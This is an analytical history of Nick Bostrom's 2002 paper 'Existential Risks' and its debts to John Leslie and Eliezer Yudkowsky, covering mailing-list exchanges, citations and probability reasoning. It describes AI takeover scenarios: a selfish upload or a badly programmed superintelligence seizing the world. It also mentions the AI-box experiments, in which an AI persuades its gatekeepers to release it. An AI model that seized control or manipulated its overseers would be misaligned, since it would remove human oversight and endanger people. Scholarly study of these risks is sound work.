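- In a **shriek**, there are posthumans, but they realise only a very small part of what would be possible and desirable. One selfish mind might take over and arrange the world to suit itself.
- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things we value, for instance because competition favours those who do without them.

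### What Leslie had covered in 1996

Most of the bangs were not new. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie had surveyed the ways humanity might die out in *The End of the World* (1996), which its publisher describes as the first comprehensive survey. The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced Leslie's list of dangers in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, his 1996 review of the book for Times Higher Education. Ten of Bostrom's eleven bangs have some counterpart in that list, including nanotechnology, physics experiments and a catch-all for the unforeseen. The exception is the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down.

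In *The end is nigh*, an article that appeared a month before the book, Leslie (1996) put gray goo two or three centuries away and considered ordinary computers the main threat in the near future, because they helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down. He also reported that some AI researchers would welcome the replacement of all humans by computers, and added that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves". He mentioned the replacement of humans again in the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999). Leslie didn't explain in the 1996 article why computers would want to replace anyone. Bostrom's explanation was that people might give a superintelligence the wrong goals by mistake.

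The larger difference is in the definition. Leslie asked whether the human race would survive, so by his standard it would be a success if a world government stopped all technical progress and kept people as they are for a million years. Bostrom called this outcome a "crunch", and in his scheme it is as final as extinction.

Bostrom pointed out that giving up dangerous technology cannot prevent an existential disaster, because under his definition a failure to develop advanced technology would itself be one. This is true only because he built a transhumanist value into the definition. Somebody who would be content with a million quiet years of human life has no reason to accept that definition.

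The definition also leaves open a question that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued about in December 1998, which was how much the survival of present people should count. One can't identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable, and Bostrom considered the view that a desirable future must include many of the people then alive. On that view, even a perfectly smooth transition to a posthuman world would be an existential disaster if it came eighty years later, because nearly all of them would have died. He gave the death rate as 150,000 people a day, and said that he would not try to resolve the question in the paper.

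### The place of AI in the scheme

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in third, and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, ahead of engineered viruses and accidental gray goo. He meant the order as a starting point for discussion and assigned no probabilities.

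AI is more important in the paper than its fourth place suggests, because it also appears in all three of the specific shrieks. The first is a takeover by an upload. In Bostrom's scenario, somebody copies a human mind to a computer before anyone has built human-level AI. People then improve the copy by running it faster or tidying up its design, until it can work out further improvements itself. If this happens suddenly enough, one upload becomes superhuman while everybody else remains about as clever as before. It might then prevent others from uploading and arrange the posthuman world according to its own preferences.

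The second shriek is a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. The third is a repressive world government, which Bostrom thought a small group could set up if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. The three shrieks differ in who is at fault. An upload may be selfish because the original person was, a flawed superintelligence results from careless programming, and a repressive world government results from a superintelligence that does exactly what its owners want.

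Bostrom thought a conventional war between people and robots of about human intelligence was extremely unlikely. Such wars are common in films, and he warned elsewhere in the paper that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. He noted that few stories have humanity suddenly going extinct with nothing to replace it.

The bad superintelligence doesn't fit well among the bangs, in which intelligent life from Earth dies out. If a superintelligence kills every human and carries on, intelligent life from Earth still exists, because the machine is intelligent and comes from Earth. In a note on the crunches, Bostrom says that a superintelligence that merely holds humanity back for ever would be a shriek, unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. By the same reasoning, a machine that kills everyone could be a shriek too. Bostrom split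 what is essentially one failure between two lists, so its rank in either doesn't show how likely he thought it was overall.

### The solar system as a calculator

Bostrom used Minsky's scenario to explain how a badly programmed superintelligence could kill everyone. In the scenario, a machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem and kills the person who posed it. He referred readers to "Friendly AI" for further analysis.

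Bostrom described the mistake as promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. People want the solution only as a means to something else, but the machine pursues it as an end in itself and would sacrifice anything else to get it.

Some invented figures show how little the machine needs to gain. Suppose it has a 99% chance of solving the problem with the computers it already has, and a 99.9% chance if it uses the whole solar system. If a solution is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything, the conversion gains it

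0.999 − 0.990 = 0.009

That is a tiny gain, but the machine loses nothing it values, so it goes ahead. If it also valued human survival at 0.01, it would leave people alone. But if the problem were harder, and the extra matter would raise the chance of a solution from 10% to 60%, the machine would spare people only if it valued their survival at more than 0.5. Concern for humans therefore makes the machine safe only if it outweighs whatever the machine could gain by killing them.

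Bostrom stated one condition, that the machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to carry out its plan. He also assumed that a superintelligence could understand perfectly well what people meant and still not care. He had defended this view against Yudkowsky but didn't argue for it in the paper.

The example covers a case missing from his earlier warnings, which had been about malicious or selfish AIs. The calculator harms people without any ill will, because its goal leaves them out.

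### Evolution and the singleton

Bostrom's main whimper could happen without any programming mistake. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than biological humans. Some, which Bostrom called "hobbyists", would spend part of their resources on unproductive activities. Others would put everything into growth and gradually crowd the hobbyists out. He argued that play presumably evolved in humans because it was useful, but that the most productive beings of the future might not play or even be conscious.

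For example, suppose that hobbyists and their rivals start with equal wealth, which grows by 9% a year for the hobbyists and 10% for the rivals. After 500 years the hobbyists own about 1% of the total, although they have become richer every year. This assumes that everyone respects property rights; if the rivals can take what they want, the hobbyists die out.

Society could tax the rivals to protect the hobbyists, but it would then fall behind a society that didn't. Bostrom concluded that the only remedy may be a singleton, his term since at least 1998 for a world order with a single agent at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could contain many groups and ways of life.

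Bostrom presented this reasoning as a suggestive story, not a proof. Its conclusion is awkward for the rest of the paper, which lists a misguided world government among the crunches and a repressive one among the shrieks. Because a singleton has no rivals, it can stop competition from destroying what people value, but nobody can correct it if its values are wrong. Whether it would reduce the total risk depends on how likely it is to start with good values, which Bostrom did not estimate.

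### The figure of 25%

Bostrom gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He didn't calculate the figure. He described a direct method for finding the chance of escaping every disaster, which is to give each one a probability and subtract the sum from one, but he never assigned the probabilities. The method works only for mutually exclusive disasters. Ten independent risks of 10% each leave a 35% chance of escaping them all, but this method would put the chance at zero.

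He also discussed indirect evidence about the size of the risk. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and the colonisation of space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, our prospects are poor. But Bostrom thought it could easily be behind us, since the origin of the first self-copying molecules might have been improbable enough. We can therefore infer little from this argument.

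In his article, Leslie had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then used the "doomsday argument" to raise it to 40%. About one in ten of all the humans born so far is alive today. If humanity died out soon, our place in its history would be fairly ordinary. If it lasted for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when we do. Leslie argued that since it would be surprising to be so exceptional, we should think early extinction more likely than we did before.

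Applied in full to Leslie's numbers, the argument gives a much higher figure:

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0001) = 98%

So he evidently gave it only partial weight. According to Bracewell's review, the book puts the chance of surviving five centuries at perhaps 70%, a risk of 30%.

In "Predictions from Philosophy?", Bostrom said he had once thought the doomsday argument flawed but was no longer certain. By the time of "Existential Risks", he believed that it might be sound in theory, but that some of the conditions for applying it to humanity don't hold. He could not use it to support his 25% figure, but he did draw a pessimistic conclusion from his own simulation argument. According to that argument, people who don't believe they are living in a simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilisation has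 members who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. Humanity could survive in the second case, so the argument doesn't imply any particular probability of disaster.

The two men's figures also measure different things. Leslie's covers extinction within 500 years, while Bostrom's covers all four classes of disaster and has no time limit. Bostrom's figure is therefore not an estimate of the danger from AI, or even of the danger of extinction. His case for action doesn't depend on it, because he argued that a total risk of 1% would still deserve very serious attention given what is at stake.

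### Maxipok

Bostrom derived a rule of thumb from the size of the stakes, which he called maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is one that avoids existential disaster. He did not claim the rule always holds, since people have other moral aims, but he thought reducing existential risk should take priority when someone acts out of concern for humankind as a whole.

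Bostrom contrasted his maxipok rule with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can remove every existential risk, so the worst case is always that we are about to die. Under maximin, we should therefore choose whatever would be best if the end were near, which Bostrom said implies that we should all start partying.

Yudkowsky had already written something similar in "The Plan to Singularity". His first rule for choosing between futures was "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently". He defined failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevents the Singularity for ever. He discusses these priorities in the sections "Principles of navigation" and "Deadlines". Both headings are in the table of contents he posted on 1 January 2000, but the wording of the sections is certain only from April 2001.

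The two rules can lead to opposite choices. In the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that people were in no position to be "picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. Under Maxipok the kind matters, because a superintelligence with faulty goals would bring about a Singularity that is also an existential disaster. Suppose a fast programme has a 90% chance of reaching the Singularity, but a third of those Singularities are shrieks. A slower programme has an 80% chance, and only a tenth of them are shrieks. Someone who would accept any kind of Singularity would choose the fast programme, but someone following Maxipok would choose the slower one, because it has a 72% chance of an okay outcome rather than 60%.

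Maxipok is the better rule here, but it is hard to apply. It requires probabilities that nobody knows, and it treats all okay outcomes as equally good. Its results therefore depend heavily on how poor a future must be to count as a shriek, which Bostrom did not specify.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential. Someone would always violate a ban, and in the case of self-copying robots a single violation could be fatal. He thought people had some influence on the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, researchers should develop vaccines before anyone develops new biological weapons.

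Superintelligence was one of the technologies that Bostrom wanted to speed up. He argued that humanity will have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence developed before nanotechnology could advise on policy and shorten the time between dangerous nanorobots becoming possible and people having defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that it might be better to have nanotechnology first if uploads are a safer route to superintelligence than AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

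Bostrom thought that if a country refused to accept controls on nanotechnology that can build almost anything atom by atom, other states should be ready to attack it as a last resort. He suggested nothing similar for superintelligence, although he thought a single mistake with it could be as irreversible as one with nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky had argued for the same order more than two years before Bostrom's talk. In 1996 he still ranked AI last among the technologies he wanted. But on 5 January 1999, in *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky 1999), he told the list that humanity's primary hope of survival was "a quick kill via AI", before somebody used nanotechnology to reduce the Earth to gray goo. This is the earliest dated statement of the argument among the texts compared. On 27 June, in *EXTRO4* (Yudkowsky 1999), he said he had just started work on "The Path to Singularity", which was probably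 the beginning of the Plan.

In the Plan he estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He expected nanotechnology around 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. To come before nanotechnology, AI would have to arrive about ten years sooner, which he thought possible because it was easy to invest in. Uploading would have to arrive thirty years sooner, which he thought basically impossible. He set 2010 as the target for completing his AI, but preferred 2005.

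If nanotechnology arrived first anyway, he wanted some people to survive in space stations. He also wanted to have a design ready for a "brute-force" AI, which would use the enormous computing power of the new machines to make up for its lack of intelligence.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both concluded that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, so he thought AI had to come first. In August 1999 he guessed that military goo would follow the first nanotechnology within three months, and that there would never be a shield against it. Bostrom expected adequate defences to be developed eventually, and wanted a superintelligence to shorten the time before they existed.

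Den Otter objected to Yudkowsky's version on the list that August. He argued that a superintelligence would be a far more formidable weapon than nanotechnology, because people can trick, avoid or destroy mindless goo, but a superintelligence would keep finding new ways through their defences. He preferred uploading and saw no reason to trust an AI more than himself.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, replied that it makes no difference whether a weapon vaporises the Earth or only burns it to charcoal, and that an AI could at least have a conscience. But he admitted that he might not be worrying enough about the abuse of AI, and that anything powerful enough to save the world might be able to destroy it a couple of years sooner.

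His reply deals with the size of the disaster but not with its probability, which is the weak point in Bostrom's version too. That humanity must face superintelligence at some point doesn't mean that the danger is the same whenever it does so. Suppose there is a 30% chance that superintelligence ends in disaster, whenever it comes. The chance for nanotechnology is 20% if people face it alone, and 2% if a superintelligence helps them. The chance of surviving both is then

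- superintelligence first: 0.70 × 0.98 = 69%
- nanotechnology first: 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%

So Bostrom's order is better. But if hurrying raises the danger from superintelligence to 45%, his order gives only 0.55 × 0.98 = 54%, and waiting is better. With these invented figures, his order loses its advantage once hurrying raises the danger above about 43%. Bostrom had himself told Yudkowsky in 1998 that it might be right to postpone the Singularity for a year to improve people's chances.

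The best answer to this objection is that waiting might not gain much time. Both men expected advanced nanotechnology to lead quickly to superhuman AI, since it would provide extremely fast computers, and a brute-force AI running on them could be more dangerous than a carefully designed one. That is a good reason not to want nanotechnology first, but it doesn't justify rushing AI unless nanotechnology is close. Yudkowsky thought it was, but it had not arrived by his deadline of 2010, so a team that had cut corners on safety to meet that deadline would have taken the extra risk unnecessarily.

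## Citations, acknowledgements and later accounts

Bostrom and Yudkowsky replied to each other's messages on the Extropians list in 1998 and 1999. Their earliest known citations of each other in longer texts date from the spring of 2001. The table lists the known citations and acknowledgements up to 2002, including two cases where Bostrom thanked other people but not Yudkowsky.

| Date | Text | What it contains |
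|---|---|---|
| 1997, revised 1998 | Bostrom, "How Long Before Superintelligence?" | Thanks to Finney, Hanson, Feynman, Sandberg and McCluskey; no mention of Yudkowsky in the body or acknowledgements |
| 2001, published March 2002 | Bostrom, "Existential Risks", on badly programmed superintelligence | A reference to Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI 0.9" for further analysis |
| 2001, published March 2002 | The same paper, on singletons | A second reference to "Friendly AI 0.9", for a friendly superintelligence |
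| 2001, published March 2002 | The same paper, in its general references on superintelligence | The 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity, to which Yudkowsky contributed |
| 2001, published March 2002 | The same paper, acknowledgements | Thanks to Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, among others, but not to Yudkowsky |
| Probably June 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, policy chapter | Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and the place of AI in his list of "bangs" |

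Yudkowsky's absence from the 1997 paper is only weak evidence that Bostrom hadn't read his essay. Bostrom was thanking people for suggestions on earlier versions, and he could have read the essay without asking Yudkowsky for comments. The idea the two texts most obviously share, AIs that build better AIs, was already in Good's paper, so the overlap doesn't show that Bostrom had read the essay either.

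The acknowledgements are a better guide to whom Bostrom worked with. He later hired Sandberg as one of the first researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford in 2005. Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about the institute, that Drexler also joined, so some of its senior staff were people Bostrom had thanked.

### Bostrom's two references to "Friendly AI"

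Bostrom probably added his reference to *Creating Friendly AI* in April or May and left it unchanged until his paper came out the following March. He cites version 0.9, at the web address that Yudkowsky gave in his April announcement. According to the work's version history, Yudkowsky released a slightly corrected version six days after version 0.9, another on 18 May, and version 1.0 four weeks after that.

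The two men may also have discussed their drafts in person. In *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky said he hoped to talk about his text at the institute's gathering "this weekend". Bostrom presented an early version of "Existential Risks" at the institute's April 2001 gathering, which was almost certainly the same one. There is no known record of them talking there.

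Bostrom's first reference concerns the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. He doesn't name Minsky, who had used the example in a talk the previous autumn. Bostrom could have heard it from someone who was at the talk, but Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" is the most likely source, since Bostrom refers readers to it for more on the subject.

The second reference is weaker evidence of influence. Bostrom gave a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples of a singleton. He had been using the idea of a singleton since at least 1998, so he didn't get it from a 2001 text. Yudkowsky's counterpart to the singleton was the Sysop.

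Their reasons for wanting a single power at the top also differed. Bostrom wanted one to protect his "hobbyists" from competition. Yudkowsky imagined each new AI ruling its own territory. He thought most would be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and consume everybody who had no superintelligence to protect them. He compared the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, for instance, the chance of at least one among a hundred would be 63%.

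### Where the subgoal wording came from

Bostrom explains the calculator disaster by saying that programmers could "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". There is good, though circumstantial, evidence that he took the terms "subgoal" and "supergoal" from Yudkowsky.

The word "subgoal" is weak evidence of borrowing, because AI researchers had used it for decades and both men had discussed subgoals on the list. "Supergoal" is more distinctive. In his 1997 and 1999 messages on what a superintelligence would want, Bostrom wrote about ultimate goals and fundamental values. Yudkowsky's announcement of 18 April 2001 mentioned "programmer-affirmed supergoals", and its table of contents included the headings "Coherent supergoals" and "Subgoal stomp". Bostrom's sentence appears in a paper whose first version dates from the same year, and two sentences later he cites the text with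 those headings.

Yudkowsky also comes close to the whole phrase in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he predicts that people who try to regulate AI will make the mistake of "turning subgoals into supergoals to make them more 'absolute'". He could have written this before Bostrom wrote his sentence, because the April table of contents already lists the section on regulation. But the wording is known only from the later version, so the order is uncertain.

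The two sentences also describe different mistakes. Yudkowsky's regulators promote a subgoal deliberately because they think an absolute rule is safer, while Bostrom's programmers do it by accident. Bostrom very probably borrowed the terms and may have put the phrase together himself.

Bostrom already had the general idea that a machine might pursue the wrong thing for its own sake, as his January 1997 posts on motivation show. In 2001 he seems to have gained from Yudkowsky terms for describing this mistake, and an example in which the machine kills people without wishing them any harm.

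### Bostrom's name in "Creating Friendly AI"

Yudkowsky begins his policy chapter by writing that AI is what Bostrom calls an existential risk, and he quotes Bostrom's definition in full. He says that most forms of unfriendly AI would be a "bang", and that badly programmed superintelligence is fourth of the eleven bangs Bostrom lists in order of probability. "Existential Risks" is the only work by Bostrom in the book's reference list, which does not include the exchanges of 1998 and 1999.

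The date of this passage is uncertain. The surviving copy is a later reissue that cites the paper as "Bostrom (2002)", although Yudkowsky launched the book in June 2001. He may have added the passage afterwards, but it is more likely that the editors of the reissue updated the references, since one entry has an access date in November 2012. The version history ends on 15 June 2001, so Yudkowsky would have had to add the passage later without recording the change.

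There is also some evidence that the editors did not change the chapter's text. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) quotes two sentences from the chapter's section on regulation, and both are in the reissue. That makes the rest of the chapter more trustworthy, but it doesn't show when the passage on Bostrom was written. If the passage was in version 1.0, Bostrom had numbered his eleven bangs by June 2001, nine months before he published them.

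Yudkowsky used the concept to argue against panic. He worried that people who find every existential risk equally unacceptable would compare risks badly. They might prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk, and a 95% chance of running a 90% risk, to a plan with a certain risk of 20%. The total risk of the first plan is

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

which is more than four times that of the second. Yudkowsky had particular opponents in mind. He thought that people who wanted to give up AI altogether were choosing the first plan, because a ban would fail and leave the work to less careful groups.

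Yudkowsky makes another argument in the chapter that is very close to one of Bostrom's, this time without citing him. He writes that AI should come before nanotechnology because success with AI would reduce the danger of nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger of AI. Bostrom gives the same reason in "Existential Risks". Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting AI first had earlier been his fear of a nanotechnology war.

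Either man could have got the comparison from the other in the spring of 2001. The April table of contents already lists a section comparing Friendly AI with other technologies, but doesn't show what Yudkowsky argued in it. Both men were responding to the computer scientist Bill Joy's article "Why the future doesn't need us" (2000), which proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky criticises Joy by name, and Bostrom cites the article and thanks Joy for discussions. Anyone who rejected Joy's proposal had to consider which technology should come first, so they could have reached the same answer independently.

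In a footnote to his description of the Sysop, Yudkowsky discusses the danger that minds able to copy themselves very fast would multiply until everybody was poor. He traces the problem to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which appeared eight years before Hanson's article on uploads. Bostrom raised the same problem on the list in August 1998, and could therefore have got it from Drexler, Hanson or both.

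### Bostrom's ethics paper of 2003

Bostrom draws more on Yudkowsky in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003). He cites *Creating Friendly AI* and the AI-box experiments of 2002, and writes that the top goal of a superintelligence should be friendliness, which was Yudkowsky's term.

Most of the reasoning around these citations is Bostrom's own or older. He argues that a superintelligence with friendliness as its top goal would not deliberately remove that goal. He had defended this position against Yudkowsky in February 1999, and by 2001 Yudkowsky was using similar reasoning in his answer to wireheading.

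Vinge and Bostrom had both already written about machines that get their way by persuasion, and Yudkowsky tried to test this worry with his AI-box experiments. The results supported it only weakly, because without the transcripts nobody else could check what had persuaded the gatekeepers.

The 2003 paper also contains the field's best-known example, the "paperclip maximiser", which Ough credits to Bostrom. In it, an AI put in charge of paperclip production ends up "transforming first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into factories. Whoever first thought of paperclips, the example follows the same pattern as Minsky's, which both Yudkowsky and Bostrom had retold by early 2002.

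Paperclips do make the example stronger in one respect. A machine can finish solving a mathematical problem, but a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible never finishes, because there can always be more.

### Later accounts

Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanist thought supports the view that he and Yudkowsky drew on common sources. Bostrom gives Good's account of the intelligence explosion and praises the best discussions on the mailing lists. The dated messages fit this view, since list members were discussing dangerous AI before Yudkowsky announced his first essay. But Bostrom had taken part in the movement he was describing, so his history isn't an independent check on his own role.

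Bostrom (2009) later made the more specific claim, writing in the third person, that his paper "Existential Risks" introduced the concept. The claim appears in a survey of writing on the subject, where he counts one major paper, his own, and three serious books, by Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and the legal scholar Richard Posner. The dated texts support him if the concept includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Yudkowsky's policy chapter is particularly good evidence, because he attributes the term to Bostrom and had no reason to give away credit for his own idea.

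Some later readers have concluded from the December 1998 exchange that Bostrom was right and that Yudkowsky adopted his view in about 2003. One forum comment quotes Bostrom's doubt that superintelligence implies morality and his mention of a planned paper on control that he seems never to have written. The quotations represent the disagreement fairly, but Yudkowsky had already made the main change in his views by September 2000.

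Yudkowsky's view of how hard the problem was changed between 2001 and 2004, so he could reasonably remember a second change of mind around 2003. Bostrom didn't necessarily cause either change. He probably had some influence on the first, because he had made the relevant arguments in messages to Yudkowsky in 1998 and 1999, but the reference list of *Creating Friendly AI* doesn't include those messages.

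The exchange also gives an incomplete picture of what each man contributed, because it leaves out the arguments about lost goals and convergent subgoals that Yudkowsky made after December 1998. Bostrom had nothing comparable in print at the time.

Ough's chapter is the fullest of these accounts, and the dated texts support some of it. He says that Yudkowsky "often corresponded with Bostrom", and the public messages confirm this for the winter of 1998–99. It is not known whether the two men also wrote to each other privately.

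Some of Ough's dates are too late. He writes that Bostrom was studying existential risks "as early as 2001". That date is right for the term "existential risks", but Bostrom had already warned the list about the danger from AI in September 1996. A historian could easily miss that message, since even Muehlhauser thought posts that old were private.

Ough also dates Bostrom's simulation argument to 2003, when it appeared in a philosophy journal. Bostrom had already cited a working paper on it, which he dates to 2001, in "Existential Risks". Ough mentions Plato, Descartes and the film *The Matrix* (1999) among the earlier versions of the idea. He doesn't mention Yudkowsky's sentence on the subject in "Singularity Analysis", which is older than the film.

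Ough describes Yudkowsky as a writer outside academia whose later work with Bostrom symbolised the entry of his ideas into it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter drafted for a Cambridge handbook, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) discuss machines that might harm people and machines that might themselves deserve moral consideration.

The joint chapter is a reasonable choice of symbol, though Bostrom had cited "Friendly AI" in a journal nine years earlier, and Yudkowsky's own chapter on general intelligence had appeared in 2007. Transhumanists had founded the journal, so the 2002 citation probably did little to make Yudkowsky known among other philosophers.

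Far more people learned about the danger from Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and that Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Readers who first met these ideas there would naturally credit them to Bostrom, including those he had taken from Yudkowsky, Minsky or the list.
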